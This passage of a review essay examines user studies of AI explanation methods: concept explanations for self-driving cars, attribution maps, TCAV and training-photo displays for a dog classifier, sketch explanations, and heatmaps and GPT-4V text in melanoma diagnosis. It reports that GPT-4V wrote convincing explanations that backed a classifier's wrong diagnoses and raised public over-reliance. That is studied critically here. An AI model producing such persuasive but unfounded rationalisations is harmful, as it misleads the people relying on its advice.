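To test more people, Kenny and colleagues recreated the three situations online for 120 participants. Half were in a control group that received a generic explanation instead of the concepts. Participants rated how far they agreed with the driver's original, mistaken belief. Average agreement was 3.37 with the concepts and 5.46 without them, a large difference.

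However, the concepts pointed towards the right answer in all three situations, so a participant who believed the concepts would have done as well as one who thought critically about them. The experiment needed some misleading explanations to tell these participants apart.

The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* describes two online experiments from the version of the study that *Nature* published in September 2026. One involved nine experts from Motional and 30 non-experts. The other used 99 people's answers to compare the concepts with information about speed and steering. The concepts helped people predict the car's behaviour, including in surprising situations. Whether the concepts prevent crashes is unknown. Drivers also needed time to interpret the probabilities, and doing so could distract them on a real road.

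### Looking for a flaw that nobody has mentioned

Someone checking a new model usually doesn't know what might be wrong with it. Adebayo and colleagues, whose tests on hospital tags showed that attribution maps can highlight features a network ignores, also studied how people use explanations. They recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to judge a dog-breed classifier. These participants were checking a model rather than taking its advice, but the researchers did not select them for knowledge of dogs.

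Some of the classifiers relied on an irrelevant signal that the researchers had added to the training photos, and others were sound. The researchers warned one group of participants, but not the other, that there might be such signals. Participants saw the classifier's predictions alone or with one of three explanations: an attribution map, TCAV scores for named concepts, or the training photos that had most influenced a prediction. They then rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings.

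| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Attribution maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training photos | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The only group that clearly rejected the flawed classifier had received a warning and seen TCAV scores. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the explanations they tested are ineffective for finding a flaw the user does not already suspect.

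The ratings suggest a slightly more favourable view of the explanations, which seem to have raised some doubt even without a warning. People who saw maps or TCAV scores rated the flawed classifier a point lower than the sound one, while people who saw only predictions rated both the same. But the flawed classifier still got a 3, the middle of the scale, which would not stop anyone from using it. With TCAV scores, the warning also lowered the ratings of both classifiers by a point, so the rejection of the flawed one may partly reflect a general increase in suspicion, though medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle this.

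The influential training photos did not help people distinguish the classifiers. In a separate analysis, Adebayo and colleagues found that this method could reveal a flaw if the user already knew what to look for and chose a test photo that contained it. TCAV had a similar limitation, because its scores looked much the same for sound and flawed models if the list of concepts left out the irrelevant signal. It also missed a blurred background even when the researchers tested for it directly.

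*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) offers more hope that some explanations can reveal unknown signals, and proposes a score for comparing how well explanation methods do this. But people may overlook a trace of a flaw that a program can measure in an explanation, so a good score would need to be confirmed with people.

*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) also uses planted faults, here as a benchmark for tools that synthesise images, and tests the tools with knowledge workers. Because the researchers know each fault, they can check whether a participant's interpretation is right, which they could not do from how convincing the participant finds an image. However, a planted fault can be more distinctive than a natural one, so success on such a benchmark would not guarantee that an assessor could spot a weak preference for lit headlamps.

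### Sketches that people can read at a glance

People might use a view more if it is easier to read. *SketchXplain* (Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) replaces heatmaps with line drawings. For a classifier of facial expressions, the program first predicts concepts such as a raised inner eyebrow and locates them in the photo with Grad-CAM. It places 24 strokes along lines in those areas, then adjusts them over 1,000 steps until the drawing is similar, as measured by CLIP, to both the photo and the classifier's answer.

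In SketchXplain's test, 176 online workers each saw 72 images, for 33 to 167 milliseconds per image, and chose one of six expressions and the facial movements that conveyed it. At 33 milliseconds, they matched the classifier's answer more often with a sketch than with the original photo. With slightly more time, they recalled more of the relevant facial movements from SketchXplain's drawings than from heatmaps or the other drawings.

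Participants said which expression the sketch showed, and an answer counted as a success if it agreed with the classifier. If the classifier labelled a neutral face angry, the program would adjust the strokes to look angrier, the viewer would answer "angry", and that answer would count as a success. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure whether people could find the classifier's mistakes.

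Their interviews show how a view can make people more confident. They asked 19 young adults from a university mailing list to think aloud while looking at faces. One participant noticed a curved mouth, then saw the same area highlighted and said, "I should be correct". The participant took the highlight as confirmation, though it showed only which area the classifier had relied on.

A view can also add something that people mistake for evidence. In another set of interviews, ten people without clinical training looked for the ABCDE rule's signs of melanoma. One display greyed out the less important parts of a photo, and a participant nearly mistook the uneven grey for variation in the lesion's colour. Another display drew a line through the middle of a lesion, which made someone suspect that its halves did not match.

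### Taking advice that is sometimes wrong

Over-reliance means following a model even when it is wrong, so researchers have to give people some wrong advice to measure it. Xu, Hu and colleagues did this in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025) with 623 members of the public who had no medical background. Each person judged whether each of 12 photos showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The model was right about 10 and wrong about 2.

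All participants saw the model's answer and its confidence. Some saw nothing else, while others also got a Grad-CAM heatmap, similar photos, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, a vision-language model. The table shows the change in people's accuracy with this help, in percentage points.

| Help in addition to the model's answer | When the model was right | When the model was wrong | All photos |
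|---|---|---|---|
| None | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photos | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written explanations look best in the last column because the model was right five times out of six. If it had been right only half the time and people had reacted in the same way, written explanations would have lowered accuracy by about 3.9 points and the model's answer alone by 3.0. Average accuracy can therefore improve even when people get worse at noticing the model's mistakes.

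Participants' overall accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%, but copying the model every time would have given them 83.3%. So people both rejected good advice and accepted bad advice. Most of the improvement came from recognising harmless moles. Half of the photos showed harmless moles and half showed melanoma, so the rise in accuracy for melanoma works out to only about one point.

GPT-4V wrote explanations for another model's answers. These explanations persuaded people but did not necessarily show how the classifier had reached its answers. When the classifier mistook an unusual mole for melanoma, GPT-4V supported the mistake by describing the mole's halves as mismatched, along with faults in its border and colour. When the classifier was right, people did better with written explanations than with heatmaps or similar photos, and this advantage was clearest for explanations that three dermatologists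 had rated poorly. The fluent wording may therefore have mattered more than the content.

The similar photos were one-sided too, because they all had the label the model had predicted. If the model predicted melanoma, the participant saw other melanomas but no moles that looked just as similar. Showing the most similar photos of both diagnoses would give people a better chance of noticing a mistake, though Xu and colleagues did not test this.

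### What changed when doctors took part

Xu and colleagues ran a harder version with 153 primary care physicians, who had practised for an average of six years. They are domain experts in a broad sense, though not skin specialists. Each doctor saw 12 photos of skin conditions and typed up to three diagnoses, without a list of options to choose from. The model was correct about 79% of the time. The doctors used its advice, but nobody asked them to judge whether the model was sound.

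Without the model, the doctors' first diagnosis was right in 11.5% of cases. With its help, this rose by about 21 points. Unlike the public, the doctors gained most from the model's answer alone (25.8 points) and least from the written explanations (17.7 points), but this difference could easily be due to chance.

Wrong advice hardly affected the doctors' accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise made the doctors resilient. But the doctors started out wrong nearly nine times out of ten, which weakens this conclusion. Their accuracy could not fall much further, and replacing one wrong diagnosis with the model's wrong diagnosis does not change the score.

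The same problem affects their measure of deference, which counts people as deferential if they were right only in cases where the model was right. A doctor who saw no advice and had an 11.5% chance of diagnosing each case correctly would get both of two cases wrong 78% of the time. Counting how often doctors switched to the model's wrong diagnosis would measure over-reliance more directly.

A comparison with 320 medical students who did the same task provides better evidence for the value of expertise. The students relied on the model more than the doctors did, whether it was right or wrong. People with more knowledge of skin conditions were also less likely to count as deferential.

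The doctors' confidence was a poor guide to how much the model's help had improved their diagnoses. It rose significantly only with heatmaps and written explanations, although the model's answer alone brought the largest gain in accuracy. With written explanations, however, doctors' confidence matched their accuracy better than it did without the model. An average confidence rating would not reveal this, because it doesn't show whether people are confident in the right cases.

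### Designs meant to reduce over-reliance

None of the explanations protected the public from wrong advice. Wrong advice did the least harm when it came without an explanation, and significantly more when it came with a written one. An insurer that wants assessors to catch a classifier's mistakes therefore can't assume that adding a heatmap or a written explanation will help.

Xu and colleagues also varied when people saw the model's advice. In one version, people gave their own diagnosis first. In the other, they saw the advice immediately and reconsidered their answer after the advice disappeared. Seeing the advice first increased the share of deferential people among the public by an average of 8.4 percentage points, though this could be due to chance. Among doctors given written explanations, the increase was 19 points.

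They recommend that people commit to an answer before they see the model's. The evidence for this is modest, because final accuracy was about the same in either order and the measure of deference is unreliable for the doctors. But the change is easy to make, and it leaves a record of what the person thought without the model's influence. An insurer could also look for model errors in the cases where an assessor's first answer differs from the classifier's.

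Their other proposals include showing uncertainty for each case and giving doctors more evidence, such as conflicting features, when they disagree with the model. They also suggest asking for a second human opinion whenever the model's advice substantially changes someone's first assessment. The experiments did not test these proposals.
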